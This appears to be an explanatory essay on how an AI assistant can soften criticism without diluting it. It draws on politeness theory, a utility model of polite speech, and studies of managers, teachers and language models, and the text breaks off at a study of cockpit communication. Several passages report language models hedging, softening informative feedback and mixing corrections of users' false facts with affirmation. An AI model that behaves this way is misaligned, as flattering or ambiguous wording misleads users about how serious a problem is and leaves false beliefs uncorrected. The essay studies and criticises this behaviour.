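# How an AI assistant should soften criticism without diluting it

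## What a request to soften criticism asks for

Softening a criticism means rewording it so that it is easier for the recipient to accept. Managers and editors have long done this, and many people now ask an AI assistant to do it. The user pastes in an angry complaint or a blunt review and asks for a kinder version. That version should still make the same case. If it drops an objection or makes a serious fault seem minor, the user may send it without noticing.

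A request to soften criticism asks for a change of tone that keeps the substance. The *tone* of a criticism is the attitude toward the reader that the wording conveys, such as contempt, warmth or formality. Its *substance* is the objections, the reasons for them, how serious and how certain they are, and what the critic wants to happen next. Softening *dilutes* a criticism when it omits or weakens any of the substance.

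Softening criticism closely resembles what computer scientists who work on language call style transfer. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021), a survey of that field, defines style transfer as modifying the style of a text while maintaining its main meaning. Formally, a system learns p(t′ | s, t), the probability of a new text t′ given the original t and a desired style s. The output has to show the new style, preserve the content and read as if a person wrote it. These aims conflict, and systems that preserved the meaning mostly managed only minimal changes of style. Today's assistants write far more fluently than the systems in the survey, but the definition still applies, and it is still difficult to change the style while preserving the content.

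### A harsh note about a board report

Suppose a manager reads a colleague's report on customer satisfaction a few days before the company's board is to see it, and writes:

> "Did you even look at this data? You left out every customer who cancelled, so the 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless. The chart starts at 80, which hides the fall since March. There is no cost estimate. This cannot go to the board on Friday until the figure is redone."

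The opening question is an insult, and the manager expects no answer to it. Without it, the report's writer would still learn everything that is wrong with the report. Three *objections* follow the question. An objection is one separate fault that the critic says exists.

The note gives a reason for its objection to the satisfaction figure. Suppose the company had 1,000 customers, 200 cancelled, and 94% of the remaining 800, or 752 people, are satisfied. Satisfaction among all 1,000 could then be as low as 75%, if nobody who cancelled was satisfied, or as high as 95%, if all of them were. The board can't tell from the report where in that range the true figure lies. The note objects to the chart because its axis starts at 80 and so can't show any month that scored lower. It covers the missing cost estimate in one flat sentence and ends with a demand.

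*Severity* is how serious the critic says an objection is. It is scored from 0 to 3, where 0 means no problem, 1 means a gap worth filling, 2 means a fault that misleads the reader, and 3 means a fault that stops the report from going out. When the score is applied to the demand, it measures how binding the demand is.

| Part of the note | What it is | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you even look at this data?" | Insult, no substance | – |
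| The 94% figure is invalid, because it omits customers who cancelled | Objection with a reason | 3 |
| The chart is misleading, because it starts at 80 | Objection with a reason | 2 |
| The cost estimate is missing | Objection | 1 |
| The report stays back on Friday until the figure is right | Demand | 3 |

These numbers are an interpretation of the note. The figure gets a 3 because of the word "meaningless" and the Friday condition, and the chart gets a 2 because of "hides". The cost estimate gets a 1 because the manager attaches no consequence to it. The scale records the critic's view, even if an assistant thinks a board needs costs more than it needs an honest chart. The Friday condition covers only the figure, so a rewrite asking the author to fix "all of these issues" by Friday would be harsher than the original, however pleasant it sounded. The manager also states everything without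 a *hedge*, a word or phrase such as "perhaps" or "somewhat" that lowers the certainty or force of a claim, and that certainty is part of the substance too.

### Face and the two kinds of politeness

The standard account of why such a note hurts comes from *Politeness* (1987), by the linguists Brown and Levinson. They build on the idea of *face*, a person's public self-image, which the sociologist Erving Goffman had brought into academic use. In their theory, face includes the wish for others' approval, which criticism threatens, and the wish to act without interference, which demands threaten. The board note threatens both wishes of its *criticized party*, the report's author.

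Each side of face has its own kind of politeness. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments or expressions of common purpose, while negative politeness reduces the imposition through hedges, apologies and indirect requests. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) illustrates the contrast with two versions of the same feedback, "I love your creativity here, and wonder if we could build on it" and "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal". For the board report, positive politeness might be "We both want the board to trust this report, so let's get the satisfaction figure right." Negative politeness might be "I'm sorry to ask this so late in the week, but could you redo the satisfaction figure?"

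Both phrases are polite, but both drop the condition about Friday. A request can be polite and still state the full demand, as in "I'm sorry to ask this so late in the week, but the report can't go to the board on Friday until you redo the satisfaction figure."

Brown and Levinson hold that the politeness a message needs depends on the sum of three quantities: the social distance between the two people, the power of one over the other, and the size of the imposition. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* illustrates the resulting range with a household request. "Wash the dishes" threatens face the most. "How about washing the dishes for us?" appeals to solidarity, and "Could you do the dishes?" respects the listener's freedom. The gentlest option is a hint, "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." Of the two middle options, the appeal to solidarity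 is considered riskier because it presumes a closeness that may not exist. An assistant can seldom tell the distance or the power from a pasted note, yet the same objections need different handling when a director writes to a trainee and when the trainee writes back.

The theory also fits some languages better than others. Dimitrova-Galaczi reports that some scholars of Japanese and Chinese criticize it because they see politeness in those languages more as an expected recognition of social position than as a strategy for protecting face. Even to say "Today is Saturday", a Japanese speaker must choose among forms such as *da*, *desu* and *degozaimasu*, each of which implies a different relationship to the listener. A Japanese user who wants a politer complaint may mainly want the right forms of address.

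Zhao and Hawkins asked 156 people and three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to write feedback on performances of varying quality. As the performances got better, people used less hedging and indirectness. The models used more of both than people did, even in praise. Those models are now old, and the study concerned writing from scratch, so it is weak evidence about how a current assistant rewrites a complaint. It does suggest that a user who asks for warmth may get hedges instead, which readers may misinterpret.

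### Kinder, more professional, more balanced

Users write "make it kinder", "make it more professional" or "make it more balanced", and rarely mention face or hedges. These three requests require different changes.

A request for kindness is about how the person being criticized will feel. The assistant has to remove the insult and should probably add some warmth. Praise is a risky way to add warmth, because a line like "You've clearly worked hard on this" is a factual claim that the manager who wrote the note may not believe.

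Professionalism is mostly a matter of formality and restraint. Cheshin (2020), in *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*, a review of research on emotion in organizations, describes a norm, at least in Western workplaces, of keeping even positive emotions in check. A professional version of the note could therefore be quite cold:

> "The 94% satisfaction figure is meaningless because it excludes every customer who cancelled. The chart starts at 80, which hides the fall since March. The report has no cost estimate. It cannot go to the board on Friday until you redo the figure."

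Making criticism more formal can leave every objection as severe as before without making the criticism kinder. Changing the formality can also change the attitude by accident. Troiano and colleagues pair the formal sentence "Please, let us know of your needs" with the informal "What do you want?" The two mean much the same thing, but a customer might well hear impatience in the second.

"Make it more balanced" is the hardest of these requests, because it has three readings.

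The user may only want a calmer tone. In that case, "balanced" means level-headed, and the cold version above would do. The manager's position stays the same.

Or the user may want the rewrite to mention true strengths too: "The survey questions are clear and the layout works. The 94% figure, though, leaves out every customer who cancelled, which makes it meaningless." The objections are just as severe, but the reader also learns what works. The note doesn't mention any strengths, so an assistant that has seen only the note would have to ask for them or make them up.

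The remaining reading of the request is *equal weight for both sides*, as in "The 94% figure shows strong satisfaction among current customers, although some may feel that former customers deserve a mention." This wording changes the manager's *stance*, which is whether and how strongly a writer supports or opposes a claim. It lowers the severity from 3 to 1 at most and presents two reasonable views, although the manager held only one. That is *false balance*, which means presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence, or the writer's own view, favors one of them.

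Sometimes a user needs a text that gives both sides equal weight. If two analysts disagreed about the figure and the manager had to summarize the dispute for the board, a summary that favored one of them would be faulty. Wikipedia editors follow a similar rule, and researchers have collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences from before and after edits that editors justified by the neutral-point-of-view policy. Troiano and colleagues quote one pair in which "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician" becomes "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician". "Exposed" commits the writer to the truth of the charge, while "described" attributes it to somebody else. That is the purpose of the edit in an encyclopedia, but a critic who made the same change would be backing away from the criticism. If "which hides the fall since March" became "which could be described as hiding a fall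 since March", the manager would no longer be asserting that satisfaction had fallen. A user who asks for a "balanced" text may or may not want this neutrality, so an assistant has to work it out from the context or ask.

### Whether anyone can remove the tone and keep the rest

In *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*, a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay, Alpert (2026) makes a serious case against the assumption made so far that a rewriter can change tone without changing substance. Alpert holds that every rephrasing changes the meaning, because wording and structure determine which ideas stand out, and because information is lost when the rewriter has a less detailed picture than the author of what the author wanted to convey. Alpert offers this as a working principle, not a measured result, but it is hard to deny if taken literally. Moving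 the cost estimate to the top of the manager's note would change none of its claims, but would still lead its reader to think that costs come first.

The problem is acute with anger because anger is informative. According to Cheshin, people feel stronger emotion about things that matter more to them, and they normally show the difference, even in writing, for instance with capital letters. A reader can therefore infer from fury that a fault is serious. In *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions*, van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015) report three studies with short written scenarios, in which participants took a person's anger as a sign of injustice and as a sign that someone else was responsible. They took regret as a sign that the person expressing it was responsible. So an assistant that softens the note with apologies might, in principle, shift some of the blame for the bad figure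 onto the manager. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, though, and readers have much less to infer from emotion when a note spells out what went wrong.

A writer can take out the anger and state the severity in words, such as "This is the most serious problem, and it alone is enough to hold the report back." In the board note, "meaningless" and "cannot go to the board" already convey most of the severity. Words are also more exact. The anger in the opening line affects how the whole note reads, but it doesn't show that the figure is a 3 and the cost estimate a 1. Anger is also an unreliable measure of severity. Cheshin notes that people exaggerate or suppress what they feel, and lower-status workers express less anger than their superiors although they feel more of it. Very intense anger tends to draw attention away from its cause and toward the angry person.

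Four experiments in *Fret not thyself* (Van't Riet, Schaap and Kleemans, 2017) bear on whether calm wording makes criticism less persuasive. They used invented news articles in which someone argued against a public decision. In one, 67 students read about a plan to cancel a Dutch quiz show. Depending on the version, a media expert was "furious" and called the plan "an outrage", was "annoyed" and called it "unfair", or was "not in agreement" and called it "unwise". The supporting arguments were identical. Across the four experiments, readers judged anger less appropriate than calm disagreement, and in the last three there was evidence that this judgment made the message less persuasive. That is encouraging for softening, though the readers were bystanders and not the people being criticized. Cheshin also cites a negotiation study in which moderate anger won more concessions but stronger anger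 lost that advantage, so anger can sometimes help.

In the quiz-show wording, the angry expert alleges a wrong ("an outrage"), while the calm one alleges a mistake ("unwise"). The researchers set out to vary only the emotion and held the arguments fixed, but they changed the verdict too. Troiano and colleagues report that it remains debatable whether anyone can change the emotion of a text without distorting its content. In one of their examples, a rewrite meant to turn fear into joy made a near-accident intentional by changing "I was going to knock down a pedestrian with my car" to "I wanted to overturn a pedestrian with my car".

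Stating the severity in words works only if the rewriter knows how severe the problem is. If the manager had written "NO COST ESTIMATE!!!", the capitals might mean that the omission was fatal, or only that the manager was tired and writing late in the day. An assistant that picks a level of severity is guessing, and only the manager can correct it. The same applies to blame. If the manager thinks the author was careless and wants that on record, it is an objection like the others and has to be stated plainly, because a kinder version will delete the insult that implied it.

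Some of what anger conveys may be impossible to put into other words. Linguists call words such as "damn" expressives, and Potts, in *The expressive dimension*, says speakers are hard-pressed to explain what these words mean. Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, quotes Potts's stronger claim that speakers are "never fully satisfied" with a paraphrase in descriptive terms. A later paper, *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered*, disputes the explanation, arguing that the difficulty may come from how well speakers have learned to paraphrase rather than from a special type of meaning. If so, a skilled rewriter could recover more than Potts's account suggests. But when a manager writes "fix the damn figure", the paraphrase "I'm frustrated that the figure is still wrong" only reports the feeling that the original vents. A user who asked for a kinder note wants the venting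 gone, but one who hoped to jolt the author into action will miss it, even if the rewrite still gives the figure its full 3.

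## How polite wording conveys or hides a negative judgement

Polite critics often choose words that fit both mild and severe verdicts, so the reader has to guess which one the critic holds. "The satisfaction figure isn't perfect" is true of the board report, but it would also be true if the figure contained nothing worse than a rounding error. An author who reads only that sentence learns that something is wrong but not how serious it is.

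*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of why people do this. In its main example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows poetry well, how good it was. Ann privately thinks it deserves 0, 1, 2 or 3 hearts, and Bob doesn't know which. She wants to inform him and make him feel good, and she may also want him to see her as honest, kind, or both.

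### The formula

Ann gives every phrase she might use a score, called its utility:

U_total(u; s; ω; φ) = ω_inf · U_inf(u; s) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pres · U_pres(u; φ) − C(u)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The phrase Ann is considering |
| s | The number of hearts she thinks the poem deserves |
| U_inf(u; s) | Information: ln P(s given u), the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to the truth after hearing u |
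| U_soc(u) | Kindness: the number of hearts Bob expects, on average, after hearing u |
| φ | The mix of motives Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative) |
| U_pres(u; φ) | Self-presentation: ln P(φ given u), the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to that mix |
| ω_inf, ω_soc, ω_pres | The weights Ann puts on the three goals, which sum to 1 |
| C(u) | The cost of the phrase, which rises with its length |

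Ann then chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to exp(α · U_total). The higher α is, the more reliably she picks the phrase with the highest U_total.

The logarithm in the information term is 0 when Bob is certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as the probability he gives to the truth approaches 0. The term is therefore far lower when Ann uses a badly misleading phrase than when she uses a vague one.

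The researchers derive Bob's reactions from a chain of reasoning. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally, followed by a speaker who chooses words for that listener. Bob reasons about this speaker to infer how good the poem was and whether she was just being nice. If he hears "amazing", he can't tell whether the poem was good or the speaker was being kind. If he hears "terrible", he can be fairly sure that the poem was bad and that she wasn't just being nice. Ann, at the top of the chain, anticipates Bob's reasoning, which is why she can care about the impression she makes.

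### A worked example with two goals

A reduced version with only the first two goals shows the trade-off. Suppose Bob takes words literally, phrases take no effort to say, and Ann gives weight w to information and 1 − w to kindness. Bob initially thinks the poem is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 hearts, but it is worth 0.

"Terrible" fits only 0 hearts, so Bob becomes certain of the truth. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and Bob expects 0 hearts, so the phrase scores nothing on either goal:

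Score of "terrible" = w · 0 + (1 − w) · 0 = 0

"Not amazing" fits 0, 1 and 2 hearts. Bob gives each of them a probability of one third and expects 1 heart on average:

Score of "not amazing" = w · ln(1/3) + (1 − w) · 1 ≈ 1 − 2.10w

The second score is above 0 whenever w is below about 0.48, so the vague phrase scores higher if Ann cares a little more about Bob's feelings than about informing him. At w = 0.4 it scores 0.16, and Ann would choose "not amazing" over the other phrase 54% of the time with α = 1 and 83% of the time with α = 10. Subtracting 0.1 for the extra word would lower the threshold from 0.48 to 0.43.

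This is a small example of dilution. Ann has said nothing false, but Bob's probability for the truth has risen only from one quarter to one third, and he expects one more heart than the poem deserves.

The same arithmetic applies to the board note, although its severity scale runs the other way, with 3 as the worst. "Meaningless" fits only severity 3, while "isn't perfect" fits 1, 2 and 3. If the author reads "isn't perfect", has nothing else to go on and thinks the three equally likely, they will see only a one-in-three chance that the fault is serious enough to stop the report. The condition about Friday would correct that impression, unless the rewrite that softens the verdict also drops the condition.

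With such strict meanings, Ann could never say "not terrible", because the phrase rules out 0 hearts. Bob would give the truth a probability of zero, making the information score minus infinity. People are less strict about words. Yoon and colleagues asked a separate group of 51 people which words fit which numbers of hearts, and the full model uses graded meanings based on their answers.

### What people chose

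Yoon and colleagues tested the full model on 202 online participants in the United States. Each read 12 short scenarios like the one about Bob's poem, one for each combination of four ratings and three goals. The speaker wanted to give accurate and informative feedback, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Participants chose the speaker's most likely words from two menus, one with "It was" and "It wasn't" and the other with "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing", which allowed eight phrases. The researchers never mentioned self-presentation to participants.

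When the speaker had both goals, participants chose more negated phrases the worse the work was, and this tendency was stronger than with only one goal. For work worth 0 hearts, they favored "It wasn't terrible" and "It wasn't bad". The researchers had predicted more negation for bad work and preregistered the test.

Those phrases are more misleading than "not amazing" was in the worked example. "It wasn't terrible" is literally false of a poem that deserves 0 hearts. If an assistant softened the board note the same way, it would write "The figure isn't meaningless, but it could be stronger", and the manager would be signing a sentence that contradicts the main objection.

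Only the full model reproduced this strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad". It accounted for 97% of the variation in participants' choices, against 92% for the two-goal version. Even after a penalty for its extra complexity, it explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version. On this account, Ann can't be both honest and kind about a terrible poem, so she settles for a phrase that shows she cares about both.

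For speakers with both goals, the fitted weights were 0.54 for self-presentation, 0.36 for information and only 0.11 for kindness. These weights depend heavily on which goals the researchers put into the formula. When they left self-presentation out, the same choices gave kindness a weight of 0.46. The weights help to predict which phrase people pick, but they are poor evidence of how much people care about one another or whether polite critics mostly protect themselves.

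Some separate evidence suggests that indirect wording protects the speaker. Listeners tend to take "not good" to mean something close to "bad", but "not bad" to mean something middling. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) ran three experiments, recruiting 60 people for each, to test whether this difference depends on the speaker. They found it with speakers known to deny, when challenged, what their words had implied, but found no sign of it with speakers who stood by the implication. They also found it with speakers who guarded their own image, but not clearly with speakers who guarded other people's feelings. This last contrast is only suggestive, because the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error. Gotzner and Scontras conclude that negation gives speakers a way to deny what they implied, and they consider this compatible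 with the account by Yoon and colleagues.

In the board note, then, the author will probably read "The figure isn't good" as a negative verdict and "The figure isn't bad" as a lukewarm one. The choice of adjective also matters. An earlier study, *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication* (Gotzner and Scontras, 2024), found that the more subjective a positive adjective is, the more strongly people take its negation to mean the opposite. But neither sentence about the figure conveys that it is meaningless. If the wording leaves a loophole for the manager to deny having been harsh, the author can also use it to choose the milder reading and leave the figure unchanged.

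### Language models in the same scenarios

Zhao and Hawkins gave the same scenarios and eight phrases to 11 language models, all now several generations old and some of them versions of the same system. They collected 30 answers per scenario from each model and compared them with the human choices. The rank correlation, where 1 means exactly the same order, was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.67 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5 72B. It was only 0.43 for Mixtral 8x7B and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the small Llama 3.1 8B's choices barely matched people's.

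When the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about the worst work, both people and Llama 3.3 70B, the model Zhao and Hawkins examined most closely, favored "It wasn't terrible". When the speaker wanted only to inform, people often chose "It was bad", but the models sometimes still softened their wording. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless makes them overuse politeness.

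The strength of this tendency depends on the measure. For Llama 3.1 70B, the Pearson correlation with human choices was 0.88 when the goal was kindness and 0.46 when it was information, but the rank correlations were 0.67 for kindness and 0.86 for information. The models also tended to give the same answer every time where people's answers varied, which affects the two measures differently. The models did give softened answers, but these figures don't show that models in general handled honesty worse than kindness.

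The researchers also left the speaker's goal out of some scenarios to see how the models would behave by default. Most models then behaved much as they did when the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind. If newer models do the same, their answers may be somewhat kind even when the user never mentions kindness.

When people and models could write freely, they rarely used negated phrases. Of 1,248 free responses, 527 paired "was" or "wasn't" with a judging adjective, and only 35 of those contained a negation. The models often gave a compliment followed by a suggestion instead. Asked for honest and kind feedback on a poem worth 0 hearts, one model praised the effort and the potential, then added that "the rhythm and flow could use some improvement". For a poem worth 2 hearts, a model given the goal of informing wrote that it liked most of the poem but that there was "definitely room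 for improvement in a few places". The first reply includes an objection but barely conveys its severity, and a poet who received either reply could hardly tell whether theirs was the poem worth 0 hearts.

These two examples are hand-picked, and the models usually did better. In one part of the study, 156 evaluators saw the true rating and chose between a reply written for that rating and a reply written for a different one. They picked the matching reply about 76% of the time when a model had written both, and about 71% of the time when people had. So the models' wording did change with the quality of the work, although they hedged more than people did when the work was good.

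The evaluators also preferred the models' replies to the human ones, in 66% of trials overall and in about 72% of those where the goal was to inform. This doesn't show that the models informed anybody better, because the evaluators hadn't written the poem and already knew its rating, so they didn't need the reply to learn how good it was. Zhao and Hawkins found hardly any difference in vocabulary or politeness strategy between preferred and rejected replies. They guess that some evaluators ignored the rating and the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

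Research on newer models mostly covers related tasks. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. They found that an instruction to be kind or informative changed the models' choices more sharply than it changes people's. A model asked for a kinder note may therefore make it kinder than the user intended.

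*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5, on questions from users who had a fact wrong. When the user was looking for study material or academic papers, the models objected to the error in 65% of responses, but they typically said outright that the user was wrong in fewer than half of those objections. They mixed objection with affirmation in 29% of all responses in this setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60% of its responses. A study with 300 people found that objections this ambiguous may fail to correct the false belief. Correcting a user's facts differs from rewriting a user's complaint, but the result is similar to what happened to Bob.

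Models don't soften everything, however. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, 90% of refusals were explicit and no model used any hedges. Models seem to hedge in some kinds of message and not in others, so we can't tell from a test of refusals or corrections how a current assistant would treat the board note.

### Kindness that the formula leaves out

In the formula by Yoon and colleagues, kindness depends only on how many hearts Bob thinks his poem is worth. If the poem is worth 0, Ann can score above 0 on kindness only if Bob thinks it might be worth more. To score 1, she has to leave him at least one-third confident that it is worth more, and one-third is enough only if he thinks the higher rating would be the full 3 hearts. The formula assumes that honesty and kindness conflict when the work is bad. The experiment couldn't have found a way to avoid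 this conflict, because none of the eight phrases provided one.

That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to soften criticism without diluting it. If a rewrite of the board note deletes only the opening insult, the author's opinion of the report doesn't change, so the formula gives the insulting and civil versions the same score for kindness. If the manager then adds "I can go through the cancellation data with you tomorrow," the verdict still doesn't change and the note gets longer, so the formula counts the offer as a loss.

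Self-presentation doesn't account for courteous phrases that leave the rating unchanged. Bob judges Ann's motives by how she balances accuracy against hearts, and such phrases give him no evidence of that balance. The formula therefore leaves out much of the negative politeness that Brown and Levinson describe, such as an apology for the imposition.

Adding a fourth goal, respect, could fix this, because Ann can show respect without changing her verdict. In the worked example at w = 0.4, "not amazing" scored 0.16 higher than "terrible". Suppose Ann could also say "It was terrible, but I'll help you fix it". If the offer of help added more than 0.16 to the score after the penalty for the extra words, she would prefer this honest phrase, and Bob would know her verdict. Experiments would need to measure how much real listeners value such an offer, which the experiment with hearts did not do.

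Yoon and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They point out that real speakers can choose from a potentially infinite set of phrases. They also suggest that kindness might take the future into account, which could explain why it is often nice to be informative. In the board report example, an author who learns this week that the figure is meaningless can redo it before Friday, while one who got a gentle hint may find out from a board member.

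Giving reasons can make criticism kinder as well. Adding "because it excludes everyone who cancelled" to "The figure is meaningless" shows the author what to fix. A critic can also set a high standard and say that the author can meet it.

Honest praise is a harder case. In an earlier version of *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, Zhao and Hawkins mention telling the writer of a mediocre poem "You've clearly put a lot of thought into the structure." This may well be both true and encouraging. The formula has a single scale of hearts, so it can't distinguish praise for one feature from a higher rating for the whole poem, and a reader may confuse them too.

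## How people understand softened criticism

In the poem experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people chose words for an imaginary speaker, and no real poet had to learn from the feedback. Research on managers, teachers and pilots is closer to situations where someone needs to act on criticism. It suggests that recipients often take softened criticism to be milder than the critic intended, that critics often don't notice this, and that some ways of being kind don't weaken the criticism.

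### Managers who overestimate their own clarity

People tend to overestimate how well others can see what they think and feel. Psychologists call this the illusion of transparency. *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* (Schaerer, Kern and colleagues, 2018) examined its effect on feedback at work in six studies with 1,883 people, using real appraisals in one organization and role plays with students and online participants.

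*Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?* (Schaerer and Swaab, 2019), a magazine article by two of the researchers, describes the workplace survey of 173 managers and 566 employees at a multinational nonprofit. Employees rated how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and managers predicted those ratings. Employees took the feedback to be more positive than their managers expected, and the gap widened as the feedback became more negative.

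Another of the six studies found that the gap came from managers' indirect wording, not from employees' bias in their own favor. Schaerer and colleagues also ran a meta-analysis that included 11 of their own unpublished studies, with 1,887 people. It found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43), which is usually considered moderate.

An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the example of a manager whose employee keeps missing deadlines. The manager says "I am pleased with your progress" and asks the employee to "work on your time management skills". She believes she has told him that his lateness is hurting the whole department and has to stop, but he concludes that he is doing well apart from a few minor issues.

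Simple prompts reduced the error. In one study, 117 MBA students played managers and reviewed "employees" recruited online. The error disappeared among managers whom the researchers had warned that employees would probably not see the evaluation as they did. It also disappeared in another study when employees asked for the most accurate feedback possible. In a third, managers communicated more accurately when offered a $10 bonus if the employee estimated the rating correctly. The managers evidently knew how to be clear but hadn't seen the need to be.

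A user who checks an assistant's rewrite is in a similar position to these managers. The manager who wrote the board note already knows that the 94% figure is meaningless, and so might read "The satisfaction figure may need another look" as a serious warning. The report's author doesn't know this and may read the same sentence as a routine suggestion. Nobody in these studies was checking an AI's draft, but the results give some reason to doubt that a user's approval proves a rewrite kept the criticism's severity.

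### Teachers' comments that students misread

*Sugaring the pill* (Hyland and Hyland, 2001) analyzed the written feedback that two teachers gave to students of English as a second language over a full course. The teachers praised more often than they criticized or made suggestions, but they often used praise to soften criticism. They also hedged their criticisms, phrased them as questions and presented them as personal reactions. Some comments were so indirect that some students did not understand them.

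*Feedback on Feedback* (Treglia, 2008) studied only six students, whose teachers softened 68% of their comments. These students found the habit of putting praise before criticism so obvious that they doubted the praise was sincere.

Treglia then looked at whether other students reacted the same way, collecting 385 comments that two teachers had written on essays by 14 first-year students at an American community college. She interviewed each student, aged 22 to 55, for about an hour. Their teachers were blunter than the earlier pair. About 53% of their comments were plain directives, 15% softened criticism and 22% praise. Nine students preferred softened comments, three preferred direct ones and two had no preference. None of the students doubted their teachers' sincerity. Treglia therefore disputes the earlier conclusion that softening can cause serious misunderstanding.

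Some of the interviews fit that verdict poorly. When a teacher wrote "maybe you need to add a second quote here", a student called Yvette took this to mean "I don't have to", although she rewrote the passage anyway. Another student, Ken, said that if a teacher wrote "maybe" he "might just leave it there". Juan, by contrast, decided that he was off the subject when his teacher wrote "I'm not sure that you are on the subject here", because she hadn't said he was right.

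Yvette may have understood her teacher correctly, since a second quotation could well have been optional. Five of the students who favored softened comments said they liked being given a choice. But the manager's condition about Friday gives the author no choice. If an assistant writes "Maybe you could redo the figure before Friday", a reader like Ken might not redo it.

When a criticism is left out, the reader may take its absence as approval. A student called Bart was sure that every part of his papers without a comment was good, although his teacher thought the papers were logically weak: "Whatever is not marked, I know that is nice." If a rewrite of the board note omits the objection to the chart, the author may likewise conclude that the manager checked the chart and approved of it.

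### Tact or doubt

Hedges are ambiguous because they have two ordinary uses. "The figure is possibly wrong" can mean that the critic isn't sure, or that the critic is sure and wants to be tactful. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011) gives an example of how far tact can go. "Your report needs more work" first becomes "Your report might need a little more work", and then "Good reports need work". The last version is true of any report, so the author learns nothing about this one unless they guess why the critic mentioned it.

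Researchers have studied this ambiguity mainly through the word "some". Suppose you give a speech to seven people, and one of them, Denise, tells you afterwards, "Some people hated your speech." Logically, "some" is compatible with "all", but listeners usually take it to mean "not all", because a speaker who knew that everybody hated it would normally say so. Denise, however, has a reason to avoid saying "everybody", because it would hurt you.

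A small calculation shows what this does to the information in her sentence. Suppose you think it equally likely that three of the other six listeners hated the speech or that all six did, and Denise knows which. If she is blunt, she says "some" for three and "everybody" for six. If she is tactful, she says "some" in both cases. Let t be the probability you give to her being tactful. After you hear "some", the probability that all six hated the speech is

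P(all six, given "some") = 0.5t / (0.5t + 0.5) = t / (1 + t)

If you are certain she is blunt (t = 0), you can rule out the worst case. If you think there is an even chance that she is tactful, the probability of the worst case is one third. If you are certain she is tactful, it is one half, the same as before she spoke.

People do reason roughly this way. In *When some is actually all*, Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) gave 53 students short stories in which the student had written a poem or contributed a recipe. When told that "some people loved" it, 17% thought it possible that everyone had loved it, while 42% thought it possible that everyone had hated it when told that "some people hated" it.

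That difference might have come from the word "hated" rather than from politeness, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 120 students. Some read about a chili they had cooked themselves, and others about one from a restaurant. The negative wording made "some" more compatible with "all" only when the listener had cooked the chili, which suggests that listeners were allowing for tact.

In a third experiment, 50 students judged speakers who knew exactly how many of six people had hated or loved the listener's work and said "some". Speakers who said "some" had hated it were rated 7.3 out of 10 for kindness when all six had, compared with 5.7 when only three had. Averaged over the "hated" and "loved" stories, ratings for accuracy and honesty fell from 7.1 when "some" meant three people to 3.0 when it meant all six. So an assistant that hedges on the manager's behalf may make the manager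 seem kind but less honest, at least to an author who realizes that the hedge was only tact.

Recognizing tact also seems to take effort. Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011), in *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, gave similar stories to 356 students and asked half of them to memorize a pattern of dots at the same time. Without the extra task, 55% thought that everybody might have hated their work, compared with 44% with it. The drop was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not have been significant on a two-sided one, so it is weak evidence that busy readers take hedges more literally.

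Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018) later confirmed the main effect in *Believing What You're Told* but explained it differently. They argue that listeners understand Denise to mean "not everybody" but don't entirely believe her. In their first experiment, with 292 people in the final sample, 45% thought everybody might have hated the speech, against 32% for "loved". In their second experiment, Denise had spoken to the whole audience, and the figures were 45% and 12.5%. Response times favored their explanation but weren't conclusive. On either account, listeners were almost evenly split over whether everybody might have hated the speech, even when Denise knew the answer.

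In their first experiment, they also asked participants whether Denise meant that the speaker should give the speech again. Only 7% of those who heard "hated" thought so. The hedge made the extent of the failure unclear, but hardly anybody mistook the remark for encouragement. However, Denise kept the strong word "hated". If she had said "Some people had a few reservations", she would have softened the verb as well, and listeners might have been less sure what to do.

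An assistant that softens the board note could do the same kind of damage by writing "The 94% figure may not be fully reliable." The author might read this as a tactful way of saying that the figure is worthless, or as a doubt that a quick check could resolve, even though the manager was certain. Schaerer and Swaab advise managers to ask employees to repeat the feedback in their own words. That would expose the misunderstanding, but an author who gets the note by email may never have that conversation.

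### Hints in the cockpit

Pilots sometimes have to correct a superior within seconds. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, note that aviation accident investigators have often found that junior crew members failed to get a senior colleague's attention or change a decision. In their first study, they asked 157 male pilots from three American airlines (69 captains and 88 first officers) to write down exactly what they would say in eight incidents. In one, the other pilot is flying toward thunderstorms that the radar shows 25 miles ahead.

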